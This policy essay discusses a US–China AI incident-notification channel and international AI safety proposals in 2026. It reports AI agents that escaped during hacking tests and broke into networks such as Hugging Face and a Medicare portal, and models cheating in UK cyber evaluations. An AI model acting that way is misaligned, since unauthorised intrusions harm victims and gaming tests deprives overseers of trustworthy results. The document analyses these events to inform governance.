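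Technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation in Geneva, while the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks mostly as a way to steady the overall relationship, while Washington saw them as a way to manage AI risks. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva talks lapsed after Trump took office.

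### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Claude Mythos Preview revived the idea of a US–China channel for AI in the spring of 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the model had alarmed both governments. Shortly before Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing that May, a senior American official said the White House wanted a channel but had not decided how formal it should be. At the summit, the two governments agreed only to hold talks on AI, and China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on May 19 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

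Each side thought the other needed the talks more. Bessent said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Both explanations flatter the people who gave them, and neither is needed, because the Hugging Face break-in that month gave both governments a better reason to talk.

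On September 20 Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met a Chinese team led by Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it under their regular trade consultations.

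The channel grew out of trade talks. This has some advantages, because the trade negotiators meet often and probably have more influence with their presidents than the Geneva delegates had. But they are not hacking investigators, and either government could delay work on the channel during a dispute over tariffs or chips. The current trade truce expires in January 2027.

Trump and Xi approved the channel at their Washington summit later that week. The White House published its account late on September 25, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both:

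| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference is harmless for now because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. It could matter if somebody later argued that "SI incidents" meant only those involving the most powerful models. The channel would then exclude attacks that use cheap DeepSeek models, which hackers have used a great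 deal.

The bigger problem is that neither text defines an incident or sets a time limit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Trump suggested they would share very little. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters on September 26, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

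Six weeks later, the two countries had still not set up the channel they had agreed on. In his November 10 speech, Bessent described it as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, and said he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the wider dialogue, The Straits Times reported. A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

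Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). During the trip, he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

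Bessent reported a more specific result, that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the rule in two ways in the same interview. One version covers "any military decisions", and the other covers only the launch of a "major military operation". An AI agent that searches a foreign power grid for flaws might break the first version but not the second. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting mentions the agreement, so there is no official text to show which version the presidents meant.

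The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed November 27 for the next round of the AI dialogue. It is unclear whether they met that day, and no result is publicly known. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is a sensible subject, which Bessent had also raised, but the two governments have not yet settled how the channel itself will work.

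### What the two sides have left open

At least four questions need answers before anyone can use the channel reliably:

- What counts as an incident? Bessent spoke of threats to national security in September and of "serious incidents" in November. Those are not the same, since a runaway agent could ruin a private company without threatening the state.
- Who answers? The negotiators come from economic ministries, but a useful reply would require people who can read the records of an intrusion.
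- How quickly must a government send an alert, and how quickly must the other reply?
- What follows an alert? The country that receives one might have to investigate, share its findings or put off a public accusation, or it might have no duties at all.

Experts disagree about how serious an incident must be to trigger a notice. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

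Chan's threshold would leave out every publicly known break-in that nobody ordered, because none did damage on that scale. Triolo's could produce far too many alerts. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by October, and officials who receive a hundred minor warnings may not read the next one carefully. A better rule would require notice whenever an agent enters a government network or critical infrastructure, even if it does no harm. Those are the intrusions a government is most likely to mistake for an attack, and the sender often can't tell at first how much damage there is.

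Triolo also says that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. It is not clear that either does. Four days after the Washington summit, the White House chose to let American companies police themselves. China requires the operator of a hacked network to report within hours, which would help Beijing learn that an American AI agent had got into a Chinese company, but not that a Chinese developer's agent had got into an American company.

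Without such reporting, even a well-staffed channel would be slow. If the Medicare portal had been a Chinese system, an American official with a direct line to Beijing might have had no information to share for the whole 84 days.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks news of an incident that affected nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. That is surely right, and it suggests that the channel needs two levels, with technical staff handling most alerts and a few going quickly to the leaders. The armed forces are meanwhile building their own line. Defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. If an agent broke into a military network, the two governments would need to know in advance which line to use.

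### An alert about a Chinese power company

In the earlier example, an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power operator's network during a test, copies some files and leaves the electricity running. Suppose the operator finds the intruder and traces it to the United States. To use invented numbers, suppose also that officials in Beijing at first think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. They believe Washington would send notice of 60% of accidents, and would also send notice after 20% of deliberate attacks, pretending they were accidents.

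In 100 such cases, Beijing would expect to see:

| | Accident | Attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington sends notice | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Washington is silent | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The probability that the incident was an accident rises from 50% to 75% (30/40) if notice arrives, and falls to about 33% (20/60) if Washington stays silent. Even with notice, there is still a one in four chance that it was an attack, which is a lot when the target is a power grid.

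An alert is useful only because Washington is less likely to send one for an attack than for an accident. If it also sent alerts for 60% of its attacks, Beijing would expect 30 alerts from accidents and 30 from attacks. The probability of an accident would stay at 50%, so an alert would not help Chinese officials distinguish an accident from an attack.

The channel also helps less when relations are bad, even though a misunderstanding would do the most damage in a crisis. If the two countries were close to a conflict over Taiwan, Beijing might initially put the chance of an accident at only 10%. Using the original 60% and 20% figures, notice would raise that to just 25%.

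Better reporting by companies would change the meaning of silence more than the meaning of a notice. Suppose Washington heard about nearly every accident and sent notice of 90% of them. A notice would raise the probability of an accident to 82%, not much above the earlier 75%, but silence would lower it to 11%. An American company that withheld the news for a month would make its own government look guilty. If the two countries build a channel that both trust, they will therefore need stricter reporting at home than they do now.

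### Evidence that is costly to fake

An attacker could easily send a message claiming that an incident was an accident, so Chinese officials should give more weight to actions that an attacker would be reluctant to take.

One factor is the timing of the warning. If Washington warns the power operator before the operator notices the intruder, the operator can lock the intruder out, so a real attacker would lose its access by giving the warning. Once the operator has found the intruder, an attacker has much less to lose by claiming an accident. In the example, the operator had already found the intruder, so 20% may be too low.

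A full list of the systems the agent entered would be even more convincing. Suppose Washington would send such a list after half of all accidents but only 5% of attacks. Receiving one would then raise the probability that the incident was an accident from 50% to about 91%. Chinese engineers could check the list against their own records, and an omission would look very suspicious. But they would have to allow for honest mistakes, like the one in OpenAI's first email about the Medicare breach.

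The agent's original instructions would be stronger evidence of intent if Chinese officials could be sure that nobody had altered them. The company could help by regularly giving an independent body a digital fingerprint of its test records, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. A spy agency could still disguise an attack as a test from the start, but it would have to prepare the excuse in advance.

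American spies might object to sending this evidence even after a genuine accident. If the NSA had secretly broken into the same power network, a detailed alert would prompt Chinese engineers to search the network, and they might find the NSA's access too. Chinese spies would have the same worry about American networks. Each government would then be tempted to send a vague message, which an attacker can fake most easily. The people who run the channel therefore need authority to send the list of affected systems without a spy agency's permission. Either government seems unlikely to grant that authority for every network, but they might for hospitals and civilian power companies.

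### How earlier arrangements worked

Rival states have set up similar lines before, with mixed results:

| Arrangement | What it provided | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | A text link between the two leaders | Leaders used it in several crises, starting with the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Rules for American and Soviet warships and aircraft that met at sea, with yearly reviews | By American counts, serious incidents fell from over 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s |
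| US–Russia cyber lines, 2013 | A phone line between senior security officials, and use of an existing nuclear-risk link for cyber incidents | Washington used the nuclear-risk link in 2016 to warn Moscow against election interference |
| Obama–Xi cyber agreement, 2015 | A promise not to steal business secrets by hacking to help companies compete, and a hotline on cybercrime | Intrusions fell steeply, then American officials accused China of breaking the promise |
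| US–China military lines, since 2008 | Phone and video calls between defence officials | China has left calls unanswered and suspended contacts |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the first hotline to communicate faster after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a message between their leaders could take half a day to send, decode and translate. The hotline used teleprinters, and operators tested it every hour. One of its early uses was similar to what the AI channel is for. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not think they were joining the war. Soviet forces could watch what the aircraft did next, but Chinese officials would find it much harder to check what an AI agent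 was doing, so the evidence sent with an alert is very important.

The naval agreement went further than a hotline because it barred captains from certain acts, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies reviewed incidents every year, including through most of the tension of the 1980s. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the fall in incidents, and both navies also wanted to avoid losing ships. The US–China AI channel has no rules of conduct so far. Trump's "joint guardrails" could supply some. A promise to keep AI agents off the internet during hacking tests would be a reasonable first rule, though hard to check from abroad.

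Moscow received the American message in October 2016 but gave a noncommittal reply. Washington was accusing Russia of something its leaders had chosen to do, and a phone line could not change what they wanted. The AI channel would have the same limit if Washington used it to complain about Chinese state hackers. It is better suited to accidents, where each government wants the other to know the truth.

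The effect of the 2015 agreement is harder to judge. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi announced it on September 25, and in June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline had begun in 2014, the year the United States indicted the five Chinese officers, and Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption. Some hackers may simply have become more careful. The agreement and an American threat of sanctions shortly before Xi's visit probably both helped, but the agreement doesn't explain the whole decline. By late 2018, a senior NSA official was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

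FireEye could at least count break-ins without China's help, which gave the United States some way to judge whether China was keeping its word. Nobody has a comparable count of AI accidents that a government knew about and failed to report. If Beijing sends no alerts for a year, American officials won't know whether China had no serious accidents or didn't report them.

China's record with military calls is the most worrying precedent. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to them. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's top official on Asia, complained in 2021 that a hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. China suspended military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The following February, the Chinese defence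 minister declined a call from Washington after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore military contacts, but UA.News notes that they have made little use of them since.

Chinese officers may stay silent because they need senior leaders' permission to speak, and because some Chinese strategists think a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. Neither reason applies as strongly to a technical message about a runaway agent. China also gains from hearing about such an agent early, since American companies run many of the most capable ones. Still, an alert that waits for a senior leader's approval could easily take longer than the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra needed, in a typical run, to get through AISI's hardest test network. The two governments could find out before a crisis whether anyone will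 answer by sending a test message every day and requiring the technician on duty to reply without seeking approval.

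## Proposals for wider international rules

Australia would have learned nothing about the Medicare breach from a working channel between Washington and Beijing. In the autumn of 2026, several other governments asked for rules that cover everyone. They hope the year's break-ins will persuade reluctant states to agree, as some earlier disasters did.

### Which disasters led to agreements

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told the public nothing for two days, until radiation set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to warn others immediately if an accident could spread dangerous radiation across a border.

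The WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks of May and June 2017 did not lead to a treaty on state hacking. Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage by an American estimate. The United States and its allies accused North Korea of WannaCry and Russia of NotPetya, charged individual hackers and imposed sanctions. UN members adopted a convention on cybercrime in 2024, but it is about catching criminals and does not cover what governments do to each other.

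Political scientists call such shocks "focusing events". Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) describes them as sudden, rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at the same time. These events often put a subject on the agenda but change policy much less reliably. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps to explain why. Policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. The opportunity soon passes, so officials usually adopt a solution that somebody has already prepared instead of inventing one.

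Both books are about American domestic policy, where a majority can outvote the people who stand to lose. Great powers can refuse to join a treaty even if most other states support it, so it also matters whether they expect to lose by agreeing.

Conditions for agreeing a convention on reporting nuclear accidents were unusually good after Chernobyl. Other countries could measure the fallout themselves. The IAEA had existed since 1957 and had published voluntary guidelines on accident notices in 1985, so the negotiators had something to work from. The convention also required little of Moscow and Washington, which did not have to change their reactors or admit inspectors and could choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. States did not adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994.

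In 2017 the harm was just as visible, but there was no cyber equivalent of the IAEA, and a UN expert group on state hacking had broken up without agreement days before NotPetya. In February Microsoft had called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from state hackers, but it would have restricted tools that the great powers were using, including the kind of NSA tool used in WannaCry. The attacks were also deliberate, and a state that intends to attack does not want to announce it.

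The 2026 break-ins that nobody ordered are more like Chernobyl, because no government wanted them. However, they have done little harm so far, and other countries cannot detect them as Sweden detected Chernobyl's radiation. Services Australia did not notice the intrusion into its own systems until OpenAI wrote to it. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, which released little radiation, did not lead to a convention. A few famous cases cannot prove a rule, but they suggest that a worse AI accident might lead to an agreement if someone has already drafted a modest text.

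### The proposals of 2026

Governments and companies considered several texts between September and November:

| Initiative | Supporters | Notable absentees | What they agreed | Link to cyber incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carolina Principles, September 2 | All G20 members, including the United States, China and Russia | None | To rely on existing rules where they can and avoid new AI regulators | Some speakers raised recent attacks |
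| Statement at the UN, September 21 | About 20 countries, including Finland, Norway, Canada and Germany | United States, China, Britain, France | To seek mandatory testing, shared incident reports and perhaps a new international body | Cites AI systems that broke into real ones |
| Security Council meeting, September 23 | Convened by France | None of the great powers | Nothing, as it was a briefing | Hugging Face's chief executive described the attack on the company |
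| Paris Call, November 9 | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups | United States, China, Britain, Google, Meta | To build common evaluation, early warning and outside testing | Covers hacking by AI and warnings of serious cyber incidents |

The Carolina Principles, which the Trump administration drafted, are the only one of these texts that both Washington and Beijing support. They are non-binding, and G20 leaders are due to adopt them in December at Trump's golf club in Florida, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Governments can more easily agree to limit new rules than to create them. But the principles allow new rules for problems that existing ones can't address, according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*. A break-in by an AI agent is a good example, because hacking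 laws generally depend on what a person intended.

At the meeting in North Carolina, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission cited a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled models, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for international standards and oversight. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wanted governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm, a standard the Medicare breach would barely have met.

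Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised the September 21 statement. Reports disagree on how many countries signed it. enikos.gr's *AI*, which draws on Politico, counts 22, The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) counts 21, and Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) counts 20 plus the European Union. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the signers want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models reach certain abilities. Stubb would prefer a body like the IAEA inside the UN, but would accept placing it elsewhere so that governments hostile to the UN don't reject it for that reason alone.

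The statement's main demand is mandatory testing before release, and it does not include a call for anyone to slow down. The demand leaves a gap, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing and training. A rule that requires more hacking tests could therefore lead to more escapes unless it also covers how testers contain the models.

Two days later, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). During the meeting, Australia's prime minister told reporters elsewhere in New York about the Medicare breach. Altman told the Council's members that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security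 Council of security risks*. He also asked for fast reporting of AI incidents and secure channels for sharing new software flaws, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). His company had sent its warning about the Medicare breach to a public tip-off inbox two weeks before the meeting.

The American and Chinese replies left little room for a binding decision. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the future "will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports his argument that governments can't govern technology they don't understand and should build expertise at home first. That advice is sensible, but in June the White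 House had told its own testing centre to stop publishing its findings. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, favoured emergency response and cross-border cooperation but accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. China sounds more willing than the United States, but it has not signed the September statement or the Paris Call.

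French President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 participants on November 9, mostly by video. The resulting Paris Call commits its signers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including their use for hacking and the risk of losing control of them. They also promise to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Developers agreed to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to build ways to shut the models down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signers will study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

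The Paris Call's signers include both OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, and Hugging Face, the company they attacked. Anthropic also signed, but Google and Meta did not. Britain and Japan took part in the talks but are not on the official list of signers, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* lists Japan among the first supporters. Bessent also joined the talks, but the United States did not sign.

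Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the text has no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that voluntary standards had already failed and that nothing would work without regulators to follow up. The wording supports this criticism, since signers promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This requires little of an American company while the White House lets the industry regulate itself.

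In the Paris Call, governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. This promise has received less attention than others, but it may be the most useful. If an Australian hospital could recover its losses from an American developer, the developer would have a financial reason to contain its agents even without an agreement between the United States and China. However, the promise covers only large-scale damage, which the agents have not yet caused.

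UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked in September for a risk management framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On November 23 he asked countries to develop one within a year, Al Jazeera reported. The framework would cover AI risks in general, and no state has to respond to his request. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to follow up when the deadline arrives.

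### Bodies that already exist

Two UN arrangements could be used to run a modest agreement. In July 2025 UN members agreed by consensus to replace a series of temporary groups on state conduct in cyberspace with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which is due to start work in 2026. It builds on the 11 voluntary norms of 2015 and is open to all UN members, including the United States, China and Russia, but any one government can block a decision. UN members have also set up a directory of national officials to contact about serious cyber incidents. Extending it to AI accidents would take little effort and would at least give countries with no AI developer of their own someone to contact.

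The other is a network of national AI institutes, founded in 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founders include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. The institutes have run joint tests of AI agents, including on cybersecurity, and the Paris Call gives the network a role in making results comparable. American specialists could therefore help write tests under a declaration that their government has not signed. However, the network has no power over developers, and a government can easily cut off its access to their models. In September, for example, the White House asked companies to keep new models from Britain's institute.

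A third requirement is an agreed account of what happened, which a UN scientific panel could provide. The panel published a description of the Hugging Face attack as the General Assembly opened in September. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council that states also need a common definition of an AI incident.

### What inspectors could check

States could agree on four broad kinds of rule, which differ a great deal in how well anyone could check them:

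| Rule | What needs checking | Can outsiders check it? | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reporting | That nobody hid an incident | Partly, by comparing reports with what victims find | Unfixed flaws and what unreleased models can do |
| Common testing before release | That the tests were sound and the tested model is the one in use | Largely, if testers get enough access | Test questions, model weights and hacking abilities |
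| Banned uses | Who carried out an attack, and whether it broke the ban | Sometimes, and only afterwards | Intelligence sources and hacking tools |
| Limits on development | How much computing each developer uses, and for what | Large sites yes, the work inside them much less | Chip numbers, customers and training methods |

Developers' incident reports can be checked against victims' findings, because most break-ins have a victim who may notice independently. Suppose developers report 60 break-ins in a year and victims find 20 on their own, of which 12 also appear in the developers' reports. The developers therefore reported 12/20, or 60%, of the cases that victims found. If those cases are typical, the 60 reports are about 60% of all break-ins, so there were roughly 100 in total. Developers' reports and victims' findings together cover 68 of these, which leaves about 32 unknown to anyone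 outside the companies.

Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The estimated number of break-ins would probably be too low, because a company is more likely to report a break-in that the victim has already found. Even so, a country whose companies reported only 10% of the break-ins that victims found would need to explain why. The method relies on victims looking for intruders, so it would work badly in countries with weak cyber defences.

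The more detail a rule requires, the more a report reveals. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested to the Security Council that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did. Investigators would learn a lot from these records, but so would rivals, who could train their own models on them, a form of distillation that wouldn't require fake accounts. Sending the victim a short warning and giving the full record only to a trusted investigator would avoid most of this risk.

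A digital fingerprint of a model's weights can show that a company released the same model it submitted for common testing, but not that the test measured the right thing. The UK AI Security Institute found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Developers also change safeguards after release. States disagree about who should see a model first, and the American threshold for dangerous hacking ability is classified. A shared test would have to use different questions from the American one, or the United States would have to disclose its questions to countries it spies on.

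Open-weight models are easier to test because anyone can examine them once they are public. The British institute has tested Kimi K3 without needing Beijing's help, but tests done after publication cannot prevent a dangerous release.

Bans on particular uses of AI would be hard to enforce, even if they seem the easiest rules to agree on. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans such weapons however a state makes them, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining. A ban on using AI to attack hospitals or power grids would also be hard to enforce, because investigators would have to show which government was behind an attack and possibly that AI had been used. The need to prove AI use might give the attacker a new excuse. States could more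 simply apply the existing norm against damaging critical infrastructure, whatever tools the hackers use.

Inspecting hacking tools in advance would be nearly impossible. Inspectors can count missiles without making them less useful, but a state that shows another its software exploits reveals which flaws to repair. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) nevertheless asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable red lines for AI, with strong enforcement. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on any.

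Limits on development would require the most intrusive checks. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large data centre, and inspectors could count its chips. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether the chips were being used to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers. A limit also becomes less effective as engineers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose states capped training at 10^26 operations and methods became three times as efficient each year. After two years, a training run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10^26 operations when the cap was set. To keep the same ceiling on ability, the states would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and inspectors would have to find runs one-ninth the size.

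Proposals to limit AI development have also raised concerns about who would benefit. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported pacing frontier AI at the UN but warned that it "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". Gomez has a commercial interest in making this criticism because Cohere is trying to catch up. But Cohere signed the Paris Call, which suggests that it objects to limits and not to testing or warnings.

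An AI agency modelled on the IAEA, the comparison Stubb makes, would face two problems. The IAEA can account for uranium because it is physical and hard to make, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. Also, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI agency with the same arrangement would require inspections of every country except the two that build most frontier models.

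### Rules without Washington and Beijing

Critics of these proposals say that rules without the United States and China would bind only countries already willing to follow them. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* raises the same doubt about the Paris Call, and The Hague Insider raises it about the September statement. Some historical cases support the critics. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them, and the treaty has not eliminated any warheads.

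The 1997 convention against landmines did better, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. More than 160 countries joined, many destroyed their stocks, and the trade in mines largely ended. Its members had used and bought mines themselves, so they could change a lot without the great powers. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left because they fear Russia, which shows that a country may abandon a ban if a dangerous neighbour keeps the weapon.

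A limit on development without the United States and China would achieve very little, because the countries asking for it build few frontier models. Rules on incident reporting and testing could achieve more, because those countries have the victims of incidents and many of the developers' customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic want to sell there. Australia plans to require reports from foreign developers, and the European Commission can already fine them. Such laws can be enforced against an American company with offices and revenue in Europe, but they would do little about a Chinese developer that publishes its model weights and sells nothing there, and nothing about state hackers.

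Europe's disunity is part of the difficulty. In their July report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Csernatoni and Pawlak identified a gap in Europe's governance of attacks by AI agents, and the diplomacy that followed did not close it. The European Union backed the September statement, by Pajhwok's count, but France, Italy and Poland did not sign it, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Skupina 22 zemí přijala v OSN deklaraci o regulaci umělé inteligence*. France then led the Paris Call, but no EU officials were on its list of participants, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. The EU, which has the strongest powers over AI developers, was apparently absent when several of its members and the two largest American developers discussed new duties.

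The United States and China might still join a narrower agreement. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, had already recommended concentrating on security risks and letting other states act as go-betweens. The two powers have accepted the principle of warning each other about AI incidents. Extending such warnings to any country whose systems an AI agent enters would not require inspectors, limits on training or a new regulator, so it would be compatible with the Carolina Principles. The main harm to American companies would be some embarrassment. The main obstacle may be that neither power has yet required its own companies to report such break-ins.

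Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and plans to put AI at the centre of its presidency, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). That gives it a forum that includes both the United States and China in the year that Guterres set for an agreement. Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada has called for a global "technology stability" body, which recalls the Financial Stability Board he once chaired. The G20 created that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, by strengthening an existing forum. It has no treaty and can't punish anyone, but national regulators, including American and Chinese ones, use it to agree on standards that they then apply at home. British officials could draft a similar standard for incident reporting before the next serious accident, as the IAEA had done before Chernobyl.
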